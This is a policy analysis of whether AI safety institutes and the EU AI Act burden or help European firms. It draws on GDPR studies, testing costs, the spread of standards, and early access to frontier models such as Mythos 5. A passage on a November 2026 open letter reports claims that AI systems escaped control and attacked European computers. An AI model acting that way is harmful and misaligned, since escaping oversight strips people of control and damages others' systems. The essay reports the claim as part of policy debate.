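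Experience with the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's data protection law, partly contradicts this argument. Johnson (2023), in *Economic research on privacy regulation*, reports that foreign companies sometimes complied with it better than European ones. He suggests that they especially feared fines because the maximum depends on worldwide revenue. The AI Act also ties its maximum fines to worldwide revenue, so American developers have good reason to take the AI Office seriously. If they do, they will bear much of the cost that critics expect European developers to bear alone.

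### What the GDPR did to European companies

Critics of European technology policy often cite economic studies of the effects of the GDPR, which the EU passed in April 2016 and began to enforce in May 2018.

*GDPR and the Lost Generation of Innovative Apps* (Janßen, Kesler and colleagues, 2022) uses quarterly data on 4.1 million apps in Google's Play Store between 2016 and 2019. The number of available apps rose to 2.8 million in late 2017 and then fell by about 32 percent within a year. The rate at which new apps appeared fell by 47.2 percent. Most of the apps that disappeared had few users, so their loss probably did little harm. The missing new apps mattered more, because developers can't easily predict which apps will succeed. The number of new apps that reached 100,000 installations fell nearly as much as the total number of new apps.

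The researchers also surveyed 650 German app developers. One in seven had removed an app because of the new requirements and costs, and one in eleven had decided not to launch a finished app. The researchers estimate that having fewer new apps would reduce the benefit consumers get from apps by 32 percent in the long run. They did not put a value on better privacy, the purpose of the law.

The GDPR seems to have discouraged investors as well. INFORMS's *GDPR Has Dampened Investment in European Tech Ventures, Study Finds* (2021) describes a study comparing venture capital deals in the EU and the United States from January 2014 to April 2019. After the GDPR took effect, the number of monthly deals in the EU fell by 26.1 percent relative to the United States, and by 30.3 percent for companies up to three years old. Jia, Jin and colleagues, in *How Does Privacy Regulation Affect Transatlantic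 Venture Investment?*, later found that American investors in particular made fewer deals in the EU, though they partly made up for this by co-investing with European lead investors.

*Privacy and Market Concentration* (Johnson, Shriver and Goldberg, 2023) followed more than 27,000 websites and the outside technology firms they used, for example to place advertisements or count visitors. In the week after enforcement began, websites used 15 percent fewer of these firms for visitors from the EU. Websites were more likely to keep the biggest firms, so concentration in that market rose by 17 percent, and companies owned by Google and Facebook gained share. Both changes had faded by the end of 2018, except among the advertising firms that regulators watched most closely.

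Fair comparisons are difficult in all of this research. Johnson notes that the GDPR covered almost all of Europe at once and also applied to foreign companies with European customers, so few companies were entirely unaffected. If something else happened to the European economy in mid-2018, researchers could mistake its effect for the law's. Janßen and colleagues had no group of apps that was clearly unaffected by the GDPR. They did find a similar fall in new apps in Apple's store, which makes it unlikely that a change in Google's policies caused the fall.

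### How far the GDPR results apply to a testing body

Very little of the damage to apps would carry over to an AI safety institute. The GDPR applied to nearly every company that handled personal data, while an institute deals with a few developers. The GDPR also reduced what companies could earn. In the German survey, 38 percent of developers who relied on advertising reported lower revenue afterwards. An institute's tests do not stop a developer from charging for its model.

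The AI Act also differs from the GDPR. Schwab and colleagues recount an argument that companies had to rebuild their data systems to comply with the GDPR, while AI developers can keep the same model and change only its documentation. That makes the AI Act cheaper to follow, at least until its rules on reducing risk force developers to change the model itself.

The results on investment are more relevant. Part of the explanation offered for the drop in deals was that investors did not know what counted as compliance or how strictly authorities in different countries would enforce the law. Investors could have the same worry about a young AI company that might soon need testing, and could invest elsewhere even before the company had any testing costs.

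Several studies in Johnson's review found that the GDPR's impact differed between EU countries according to how strict companies believed the national regulator to be. The law was the same everywhere, so the difference came from the authority that applied it. This suggests that the AI Office could noticeably raise or lower the cost of the AI Act through its own conduct. It suggests much less about DE-AISI or INESIA, which, unlike data protection authorities, cannot impose fines.

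### Whether large companies gain

If testing has a fixed cost, the largest developers might welcome it as a way to keep smaller ones out. The Heritage Foundation accuses them of this, saying that lobbying on AI rose by 185 percent in 2023 largely because a few technology giants wanted a licensing system that would protect them from competition.

Anthropic's Dario Amodei has called for outside evaluators. Constantin (2026), in *Anthropic's Dario Amodei says the AI industry must slow down*, reports that he also wants an exemption from competition law so that developers can coordinate on safety, and points out that Europe had already written much of this into law. A company as rich as Anthropic can afford evaluators far more easily than a start-up can, so his call might seem to fit the accusation. But Anthropic also withheld a model from the British institute that same month, which it would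 hardly have done if it saw government tests mainly as a way to hurt smaller competitors. Large American companies also lobbied hard against the AI Act.

Wilson rejects the accusation. The cost of training already keeps most companies out of the frontier market, and she argues that testing costs too little to make a difference. The worked example supports her, since testing adds 1.7 percent to the cost of even the small training run, and it is hard to imagine an investor who would pay for the run but not for the test. However, her argument does not cover delay or uncertainty, whose costs she did not estimate.

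Institutes could also help large companies by influencing which models customers buy. Many websites responded to the GDPR by dropping smaller suppliers and keeping the best-known ones. A bank might similarly buy only models that a government institute has tested. If the institute has time to test only the best-known models, a small developer could lose the sale even if it spent nothing on testing. An institute could reduce this risk by letting small developers apply for testing.

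In Europe, any advantage for large companies would mostly go to foreign ones, since the biggest developers are American. That makes the argument about fixed costs more serious for the EU than for the United States, where a rule that favours OpenAI over a start-up still benefits a domestic company. Mistral might gain some protection from competition with smaller European start-ups, but its signature on the 2025 letter suggests it expects to lose more than it gains.

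Governments could pay most of the fixed cost for developers. At Wilson's price, testing all 103 to 306 models that may exceed the threshold by the end of 2028 would cost $24 million to $72 million. Bitkom wants Germany to spend about the higher figure on DE-AISI every year. Paying only for small and medium-sized developers would cost far less and would avoid using European taxpayers' money to subsidise large companies such as Google.

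## The argument that institutes help domestic firms

Supporters of AI safety institutes think domestic companies get three benefits in return for the time and money that testing takes. They expect people to trust AI more once a public body has tested it. They expect a country that writes the tests to influence the rules abroad. They also expect a government that sees foreign models early to be able to warn its banks and power companies in time. A government could accept any one of these arguments and reject the other two.

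### Trust as a condition of adoption

*The EU AI Act Newsletter #112* (Uuk, 2026) reports that Virkkunen defended EU regulation at a conference. She acknowledged that Washington opposes international rules because it fears they will harm innovation, but argued that regulation designed to support innovation builds the trust that innovation depends on.

She was talking about law, so her argument applies to an institute only if distrust is keeping firms or their customers from using AI and a government test reduces that distrust. The firms must then adopt AI they would otherwise have done without, and the test must succeed where the AI Act, a private auditor or a well-known brand would have failed.

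Crum (2025) argues in *Brussels effect or experimentalism?* that AI companies cannot create enough trust by themselves, because so much about the technology's risks is uncertain. This is a reason to expect a government test to help. A government can vouch for products directly, through rules and labels, or indirectly, through liability law that settles who pays when AI does harm. He quotes the legal scholar Anu Bradford, who thinks the EU may gain a commercial advantage if consumers prefer AI that meets high standards.

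Bradford's condition is far from certain to be met. European developers would also have to share the advantage, since the AI Act applies to American models sold in Europe. A German customer who trusts AI more because of the Act has no more reason to buy from Mistral than from OpenAI. European products might stand out in countries without such rules, if buyers there know and care about the European rules.

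Crum also points out that governments are the main customers for many large AI applications. The argument is stronger here, because a ministry can make a good test result a condition of a contract. An institute can then affect sales even if consumers don't know it exists.

### Whether anyone adopts more because of an institute

For *Trust, attitudes and use of artificial intelligence* (2025), Nicole Gillespie and colleagues at the University of Melbourne surveyed more than 48,000 people in 47 countries. About 66 percent used AI regularly, but only 46 percent were willing to trust it. Roughly four in five said they would trust an AI system more if it came with assurances such as independent verification. This supports Virkkunen's argument, but people often say in surveys that they want a safeguard and then buy products without it. The accountancy firm KPMG, which collaborated on the study,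 also sells such assurance services.

Companies' behaviour fits the trust argument even less well. According to Eurostat, the EU's statistical office, the share of EU companies with at least ten employees that use AI rose from 13.5 percent in 2024 to 20 percent in 2025. Denmark led with 42 percent, ahead of Finland and Sweden, and none of the three had an AI safety institute. When Britain's Office for National Statistics asked firms in 2023 what kept them from adopting AI, 39 percent cited difficulty finding a use for it, 21 percent the cost, and 16 percent a lack of skills. An institute that tests frontier models can do little about any of these obstacles.

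Distrust may still hold back particular uses. A bank might let staff draft letters with AI but refuse to use it for approving loans, and a survey that records only whether the bank uses AI will miss the difference. The uses that firms avoid for lack of trust may well be among the most valuable.

Nobody seems to have shown that firms adopt more AI because an institute exists. The effect could easily be small, because it depends on several things happening in a row. Suppose, with invented figures, that 300,000 German companies do not use AI. Distrust is the main reason for 20 percent of them, 10 percent of those hear about a relevant test, and 30 percent of those who hear about it change their minds:

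300,000 × 0.20 × 0.10 × 0.30 = 1,800

If each of these companies gains €20,000 a year, the total is €36 million, about half of what Bitkom wants Germany to spend on DE-AISI each year. The 10 percent is the easiest figure to improve. If insurers, auditors and industry associations passed the results on and half of the distrustful companies heard about them, the gain would rise to €180 million a year.

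Public testing has changed what people buy in other markets. In 1998, Los Angeles County began requiring restaurants to display their hygiene grades in the window. The economists Ginger Zhe Jin and Phillip Leslie found in *The Effect of Information on Product Quality* (2003) that customers responded to the grades and that restaurants became cleaner. Jin and Leslie also reported fewer cases of food poisoning, though later researchers attributed that fall to other causes.

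AI safety institutes compare poorly with restaurant grading. Diners saw one simple grade for a named restaurant when choosing where to eat. The British institute's main comparison of safeguards does not name the systems, and its tests mostly concern attacks and weapons. A hospital learns little from them about whether a model will misread a patient's record.

More trust is also not always better, because buyers should become more cautious when an institute finds a serious fault. If a government judged its institute by how many firms adopted AI, the institute would have a reason to hide such faults.

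### The market for testing services

Testing AI is also a business. In *Assuring a Responsible Future for AI* (2024), the British government counted 524 companies that supplied AI assurance, services and tools for checking whether AI systems work as they should. These companies employed about 12,600 people and added about £1 billion to the economy. The government thought the market could exceed £6.5 billion by 2035 if it removed barriers such as weak demand and a lack of common standards. That would require growth of more than 18 percent a year.

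The British institute can take credit for only a small part of this. Only 84 of the 524 companies specialised in AI assurance, while the others did it alongside other work. Most of the customers want checks on finished products, such as recruitment tools, which the institute does not test. It helps indirectly by giving away its testing software and by training specialists who may later start companies. But it also tests frontier models for free, so it may take some work away from private testers.

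Testers' revenue is a cost to the companies that hire them. If a law made a French developer pay €300,000 for an evaluation, the testing industry would grow by €300,000 and the developer would have that much less to spend on research. France would gain only if the evaluation prevented a larger loss or if French testers also sold evaluations abroad. The EU is not currently well placed to export them, because most of the leading organisations that test frontier models are based elsewhere.

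That could change if more governments made testing compulsory. Stanciuc (2026), in *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call*, reports that the leaders of 21 countries and the European Commission called for mandatory testing of frontier models and a possible international oversight body. If they act on this, testing companies will have a much larger market, and those with experience with a recognised institute's methods will start with an advantage.

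### The companies that wanted a permanent US institute

American technology companies have defended the US AI Safety Institute on economic grounds. In October 2024 more than 60 companies, universities and non-profit organisations, including OpenAI and Anthropic, signed a letter asking Congress to establish the institute permanently in law before the end of the year. Americans for Responsible Innovation and the Information Technology Industry Council organised the letter. The signatories pointed out that other countries were setting up their own institutes and argued that the American one was important to the country's innovation and leadership. Congress did not pass the necessary law that year.

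The letter counts against the view that institutes mainly burden the companies they test, because two of those companies wanted this one to last. It is weaker evidence that the institute would have helped the American economy. Signing a letter is easy, and a friendly institute with no power to give orders may appeal to companies that want to avoid a real regulator. Large developers can also afford testing more easily than small ones.

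The signatories worried about other countries' institutes because they expected someone to write the tests for advanced AI and wanted an American body to do it.

### Writing the tests

According to the argument about standards, other countries and large customers will eventually agree on how to test advanced AI, and a country with a good institute will influence the tests they choose. Its companies will already know those tests and can sell abroad without preparing for new ones.

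Fort thinks institutes are well placed to exert this influence because they have technical experts, already work with one another, and can bring a country's companies and researchers together. An institute can also start work when it sees a danger and publish its method for free, which helps small companies in particular. The international standards bodies ISO and IEC, by contrast, wait for their members to propose a subject and charge for most of the finished documents.

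Fort compares three groups of countries that might write standards together. The governments that signed the 2024 Seoul declaration could work quickly and have the most expertise, but countries outside the group might not accept the results. Adding China would give the group somewhat more legitimacy but would probably slow it down. A worldwide body would have the most legitimacy but would be slow and have the least expertise. Fort would therefore leave safety thresholds and performance tests to the Seoul group and give the worldwide body subjects that need broad participation, such as shared methods for understanding how models work.

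This would suit Germany and France, which both signed in Seoul. However, Fort also found that institutes had played only a limited part in setting standards by August 2024. The EU's own standards organisations, CEN and CENELEC, write the detailed standards for high-risk products under the AI Act. DE-AISI could send them its methods but could not make them adopt anything.

Setting a standard has sometimes made European companies rich, but a test for dangerous hacking skills would help them less. In the late 1980s, European governments and telephone companies agreed on GSM, a common standard for digital mobile phones. Much of the world later adopted it, and Nokia and Ericsson sold phones and equipment around the world. GSM determined how phones and networks connected, so it became more useful to each country as others adopted it. European firms also owned important patents on the technology.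 A hacking test has neither advantage. At most, it gives domestic developers a head start in preparing for it, and Europe has few developers who could use one.

A common test could help Europe's manufacturers more. A German company that sells robots in ten countries would save money if all ten accepted the same evaluation of the AI model that runs the robots. Its foreign competitors would save as much, so it would gain no advantage over them.

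### Whether EU requirements spread abroad

The EU has often influenced companies and laws far outside its borders, which Bradford calls the "Brussels effect". Other governments may copy an EU law, or companies may voluntarily follow it worldwide. Crum explains that companies do this when they cannot easily move their business away from the European market and when making a separate product for Europe costs too much.

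Bradford expects AI to follow this pattern. In a New York Times article, summarised in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #84*, she argued that President Trump could not protect American companies from foreign rules, because they must obey local law wherever they do business. Apple and Microsoft already use the GDPR as their privacy standard worldwide.

Schwab and colleagues describe a disagreement about whether AI companies will do the same. Christoph (2026) thinks companies can mostly keep the same model everywhere and change only the documents. Christoph makes an exception for frontier models, where safety duties may eventually force developers to change the model itself, but thinks the EU can influence this only if it sets its requirements early enough.

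Iradukunda (2025) thinks this exception already applies to developers that sign the Code of Practice, because making a separate model for each market would cost too much.

Each side is right about some of the duties:

| Requirement | What it changes | Could a developer apply it only in Europe? |
|---|---|---|
| Risk report to the AI Office | Documents | Yes |
| Filters on requests and answers | Software around the model | Yes, by checking where the customer is |
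| Training a model to refuse dangerous requests | The model | Only by keeping a second version |
| Protection of the weights from theft | The developer's computers | No, if it uses the same weights everywhere |
| Evaluation of the model | The developer's knowledge of the model | No, if it sells the same model everywhere |

Developers use filters to block much of the dangerous help a model could give. A developer could switch some of them off outside Europe, although it would then have to explain why customers in Brazil get less protection. But if a developer finds a dangerous flaw while testing a model for Europe, it will still know about the flaw when it sells the model in Texas.

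Crum doubts that the AI Act will become a world standard. Social networks had to treat all their users much alike, but he thinks customers can switch AI models fairly easily and suppliers can adapt their products to each country. He is probably right about finished products, such as software inside cars. His argument fits frontier models less well, because only a few companies build them and those companies sell much the same model everywhere.

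He also thinks the Act is hard for other governments to copy because it prescribes many procedures, leaves the details to later standards, and treats high-risk products quite differently from general-purpose models. In his view, the EU is still learning how to regulate AI and will borrow from other countries as much as they borrow from it.

So far, few governments have followed the EU closely. CEPA, a Washington think tank, found that Peru had passed two AI laws similar to the EU's, and that only Canada and Brazil were drafting comparable ones. *Will the EU AI Act Shape Global Regulation* also predicts limited influence. But Schwab and colleagues report that Kenya and Nigeria are drafting some of the most demanding duties for developers among the countries they studied, so more countries may follow. The Elcano Royal Institute's *Risk without borders* argues that the rules' influence depends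 on their quality. If so, a capable AI Office could make the Act more attractive abroad by enforcing it well.

The Code of Practice may influence other countries more than the Act, because a foreign government can adopt a list of good practices much more easily than it can pass a law with 113 articles. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, calls the Code's safety chapter the clearest account so far of how the EU expects developers to test and protect frontier models, and thinks it may indicate future norms elsewhere. Chatham House's *The EU’s new AI code of practice has its critics* (2025) also describes the Code as valuable for global governance.

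Countries may also reach similar rules separately. *EU tech chief says AI guardrails are coming to the US anyway* (Stan, 2026) reports that Virkkunen thinks the United States is arriving at the same protections through its courts and state laws. But California's law on frontier models is built around "catastrophic risk" and "critical safety incidents", and Schwab and colleagues note that neither term has a direct counterpart in the EU's rules, so a developer cannot simply reuse its EU report in California.

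The Commission does not seem to rely on the Brussels effect. Uuk, citing the Financial Times, reports that it renewed its efforts to reach a global agreement on AI after Democrats won both chambers of Congress in November 2026. The Commission would need an agreement less if it expected foreign companies to follow its rules everywhere anyway.

Even if EU requirements spread, the main benefit to European companies will be the removal of a disadvantage. Mistral, for example, would no longer compete in Asia against developers that had skipped the safety work. That benefit would come from the law, whereas an institute contributes when others adopt its test methods. This can happen without any law, as happened with the British institute's testing software. Nobody has measured how much the law or the institutes have helped any particular British or European firm.

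### Early sight of foreign models

The access argument starts from Europe's weak position in AI. Dangerous abilities usually appear first in American models, and criminals may soon have similar tools. If a European institute can examine such a model early, it can tell domestic firms what to fix.

How much this helps depends on timing. Suppose the institute needs three weeks to find that a model can break into a common type of remote-access software, the company that makes the software needs another three to write a patch, and power companies need four to install it, for a total of ten weeks. Power companies are exposed for four weeks if the institute gets the model six weeks before criminals have anything comparable, and for all ten if it gets the model on the same day as the criminals.

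Software makers therefore benefit first, because they can repair a flaw before anyone exploits it. Banks and power companies benefit when they install the repair. A general warning that attacks are getting better helps them less, since they have heard it before. Early access makes domestic firms safer but seldom puts them ahead of foreign ones, because the benefit rarely stays in one country. If the software maker sells worldwide, a bank in New York gets the repair on the same day as one in Frankfurt. An institute that kept the repair secret to favour the Frankfurt bank would be doing something close to sabotage.

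Firms that can use a powerful model themselves may gain an advantage, because they can search their own software for flaws before their competitors can.

### Mythos 5 and the September dispute

In June 2026 Anthropic released Mythos 5 only to a limited number of approved partners because the model was so good at hacking. The Commission negotiated for access. On 10 September its spokesman Thomas Regnier announced that ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, had received the model and was testing it, according to *EU's cybersecurity agency tests Mythos AI model after Anthropic grants access* (The New Indian Express, 2026). He said ENISA already had OpenAI's latest models, including GPT-6 Astra.

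Euronews' *The EU got access to Anthropic's most powerful model, three months later* (2026) reports that ENISA got Mythos 5 about three months after the selected partners did. The length of cyber tasks that models can complete grows by more than half in three months at the rate the British institute measured in February. Criminals did not have Mythos 5 either, so European firms could still benefit from what ENISA found. But unlike most European firms, the partners had spent the summer using the model.

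By the time ENISA had Mythos 5, Anthropic had released its successor, Mythos 5.1, without British testing. *Anthropic skirts UK safety review amid rising AI transparency concerns* (Ruberry, 2026) reported British fears that only the US government would end up reviewing frontier models.

Those fears soon seemed justified. On 22 September Anthropic launched Claude Opus 5.5, and OpenAI launched GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna. The White House had wanted American authorities to test these models before the British did. According to Kelly, a senior official explained that the developers were American and that "this has been our policy with every new frontier model that comes out." If that is true, American authorities had taken priority over the British institute for some time without the public knowing.

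The British testers could not test the new models in the weeks before launch, when a warning is most useful, and they may also have lost the chance to test versions with the safeguards removed. After launch, they could still pay to use the models, as anyone could.

### Value or weakness

In September 2026, the White House asked for British testers to be held back because it wanted American systems to be secure first. One could take this as proof that institutes matter, since the White House would hardly have asked if early access were worthless. Europeans also give security as their reason for wanting access. The request applied only to the order of access and did not last long.

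The episode suggests that a good institute may not be enough to secure access. Britain has one of the best in the world, and it still had to wait for a decision in Washington. ENISA, which has a much broader job, got access to a powerful model in the same month. The EU's large market and new legal powers may have helped, but Regnier credited "constructive engagement", and no public reports suggest that the Commission threatened to use those powers.

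Britain lost a kind of access that the EU has never regularly had. The British institute was used to seeing models before their release, while ENISA received a model that others had been using for months.

An institute mainly helps by making access to AI models useful. If Anthropic had sent Mythos 5 to a government with no testers, the government would have learned little more than Anthropic chose to tell it. Even with an institute, Washington could still withhold access during a trade dispute, when European firms might need it most.

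Virkkunen has called for closer cooperation among national AI safety bodies. Besides giving them more bargaining power, cooperation could let a country without access to a model receive a warning from one that has it. But a developer may forbid an institute to share its findings, and an institute that fears losing access will probably comply.

### The open letter of November 2026

In November 2026 three non-profit organisations, The Future Society, CeSIA and Pour Demain, asked EU leaders to fully enforce the rules on frontier models. Two members of the European Parliament, Reinier van Lanschot and Lukas Sieper, and several researchers joined them. According to Uuk, the signatories described a "seismic shift" in risk, saying that new models had become able to carry out dangerous cyberattacks and that AI systems had escaped control and attacked European computers. They also support Canada's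 proposal for an international Technology Stability Board for AI, and say that these measures would benefit European companies.

The argument that institutes help domestic firms is most plausible for deployers, which would get safer products while developers, most of them American, did the work of making them safer. European customers might face somewhat higher prices or later launches as a result, but the developers would probably spread the cost over customers everywhere.

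However, full enforcement might not have prevented the incidents the signatories cite, because the AI Act generally does not cover tests before a model goes on the market.

"Full enforcement" also includes steps with very different costs for European deployers, from a request for information, which costs them almost nothing, to an order to take a model off the market, which could cost them a lot. Suppose 100,000 European companies use one American model and each loses €2,000 when the Commission removes it for a month, for a total loss of €200 million. If the model could cause an accident that would cost European companies €5 billion, removal is worthwhile for them only if it makes the accident at least 4 percentage points less likely. Removal would cost less if customers can easily switch models, as Crum believes, but a bank would still have to test the replacement before using it.

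Developers have less reason to welcome the letter. Mistral has the same duties as its larger rivals and asked for a delay in 2025. In The54's *Europe cannot sleep through the AI revolution* (2026), 59 leaders from European science, technology and business asked EU leaders in October for nearly the opposite policy. The first of their five priorities was "Simplification over Suffocation". The other four were larger companies, more investment, institutions that attract talent, and a strategy to compete.

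Neither group can promise European developers much. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #99* summarises research that found the AI Act was unlikely to explain much of Europe's lag, since many of its provisions had not yet taken effect. The researchers pointed to fragmented capital markets, energy costs, the loss of talent and a lack of computing power and data. More of the Act applies now, but a Commission fine on OpenAI would not help a French start-up raise the money for chips.

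The signatories want the EU to be able to check what developers report about their computation and test results. This demand depends on having good testers, and it could help European developers directly. A company that understates these figures can save money and launch earlier than a competitor that reports honestly. If Mistral reports honestly and a rival does not, Mistral benefits from an AI Office that can detect the rival's false report.
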